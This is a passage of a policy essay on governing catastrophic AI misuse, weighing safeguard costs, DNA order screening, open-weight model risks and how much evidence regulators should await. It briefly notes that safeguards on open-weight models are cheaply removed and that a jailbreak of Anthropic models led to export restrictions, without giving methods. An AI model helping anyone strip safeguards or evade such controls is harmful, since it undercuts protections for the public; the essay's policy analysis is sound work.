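The first panel expected safeguards to reduce that last figure to 0.4%. This cut of 0.85 percentage points is more than eight times what the example requires. But it came from combining safeguards on AI with screening of DNA orders, and it assumed a model much more helpful to novices than those in the 2025 trial. If the risk starts at 0.2%, safeguards on AI could hardly achieve the required cut, because they would have to remove half of a risk that includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI.

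Whether the spending passes therefore depends mainly on how much the newest models help novices, which is still unclear. The comparison is rough at best for other reasons too. A forecaster at the 25th percentile of the second panel's first answers would reject the spending outright, while one at the 75th would probably approve it. The difference between two medians doesn't show how much a typical forecaster expected safeguards to help. The forecasts also cover the whole world, so they include attackers who would switch to an unprotected model.

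The comparison shows that spending $1 billion a year is neither obviously a waste nor obviously a bargain, but it can't determine the right amount. It is more useful for judging smaller measures. A filter that costs $10 million a year needs to cut the probability by only 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, to break even, and most of the forecasts are high enough to allow a cut of that size. The cost should include the value of the legitimate research that the filter blocks, which could easily exceed the cost of running it.

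### Barriers outside the model

Someone with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still has to make it. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data such as a genome, to a living organism, and to its growth, testing and release. AI can help most with the early steps, which involve information. The later steps need materials, equipment and time, and governments already regulate some of them.

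*Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a forum post from July 2026, argues for putting the main barrier on the supply of physical materials. It calls for "minimum-viable" rules that start with mandatory screening of DNA orders and controls on dangerous materials, then add technical safeguards and early access to new models for defenders, with broad limits on access as a last resort. Screening works much the same whether the customer used a leading model, an open-weight one or a library. It also leaves everyone else free to use AI.

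This approach has the longest record, and it deals with the marginal risk problem because it also protects against attackers who never used AI. Its main weakness at present is political. American law still doesn't require companies to screen DNA orders, so the barrier is incomplete.

AI may also weaken the barrier. Wang and colleagues warn that it could merge several steps into one, reduce time and cost, or find routes that use materials nobody controls. Such routes would be the most serious problem for rules based on lists. Screening sequences by what they do, instead of which species they come from, partly addresses this. Ben_N adds that controls at a few points would fail if the whole process became cheap, local and hard to detect, but considers this unlikely soon.

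Controlling access to special materials does almost nothing to prevent hacking, which requires none. The nearest substitute is to give defenders a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) examines how developers could give cyber defenders better access to new abilities than attackers have. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Such a head start may last only months, and organisations without access are worse protected in the meantime.

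### Models that anyone can download

How well each approach suits AI misuse depends on whether the model's weights are public, because a developer that publishes them can no longer monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model. NTIA, the US agency that advises the President on telecommunications, notes that publishing weights limits the ability to monitor misuse. It adds that heavily used or very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders to remove them may have some effect. Such orders could reduce casual misuse but would not stop a determined group with its own computers.

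For an open-weight model, the design basis threat should assume that the attacker has already removed the safeguards, which is often cheap and easy. An exploitability rating based on refusals would then measure very little. Testers should instead measure how much the model could help an attacker who has removed its safeguards and trained it further on biological data. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once they are public, as RAND's 2024 report acknowledges.

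Developers can make an open-weight model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for models that analyse proteins and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the models further. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's broader view that open-weight models are "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse".

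Break-even analysis has to cover more years for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a company finds that its hosted model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it can withdraw the model after a year, limiting the expected loss to $1 billion. If the model is open-weight and stays equally dangerous for ten years, the expected loss is $10 billion, and only strengthening other barriers can reduce it.

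There are serious arguments for releasing open-weight models. They let outside researchers study AI closely, let defenders use it without a large company's permission, and keep control of the technology from concentrating in a few hands. And if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, releasing another adds little risk. This last argument holds for a single release, but every developer can use it in turn, and it doesn't apply to the first model to cross a dangerous threshold. Regulators should therefore focus on that first release and require tests before it, because no later rule can undo it.

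### How much evidence to wait for

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much a government should do before it has better evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the sender is selling something or stealing passwords, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

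This approach works best where defenders can recover and learn from an attack, as they usually can with phishing. It is less reassuring for a contagious disease, because many people could die before recovery began. But it still supports DNA screening and better outbreak detection, which would help even if AI added nothing to the risk.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence, but argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used such demands to delay regulation, and AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models. The three researchers conclude that early rules should generate evidence, for example by requiring companies to report on their models and give outsiders access to them.

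Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong by the 1960s, while the evidence on AI and biological weapons is mixed. The proposed duty to report failed attempts at misuse doesn't depend on this comparison, because it would be worth having whether or not the reports were alarming.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would also gather information, but they are more worried about regulating too early. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while spending almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers. These take years to build, so governments that waited for proof of danger would have too little time. Winter and Bullock reject the strict precautionary principle, under which nobody may do anything risky until they prove it safe, because regulation can do more harm than the risk.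 For example, they think excessive rules on nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They accept in theory that a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh a large benefit, but reply that authoritarian countries would continue the research anyway, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

The argument for preparing is convincing, and events have supported it. By early July 2026, the US government had used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos after concerns about a jailbreak. Ben_N recounts that Anthropic had to cut off all users because it couldn't reliably tell which were foreign. An agency with trained staff and suitable powers might have acted more precisely.

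Winter and Bullock's case for unlimited spending is weaker. They say the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of some good effect would justify a measure's cost many times over. That reasoning would justify almost any measure, including the strict rules they oppose. Holding back on rules can also remove options, because once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the model can't be withdrawn.

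Ben_N deals with that problem by proposing stricter limits on releases that are harder to reverse. The test would be lightest for giving customers access to a hosted model and stricter for publishing weights. This is better than treating all releases alike, because a regulator could be more cautious about the few decisions that nobody can undo than about the rest. Someone must still decide how much evidence of danger should stop an open-weight release, and Ben_N admits to having no settled answer.
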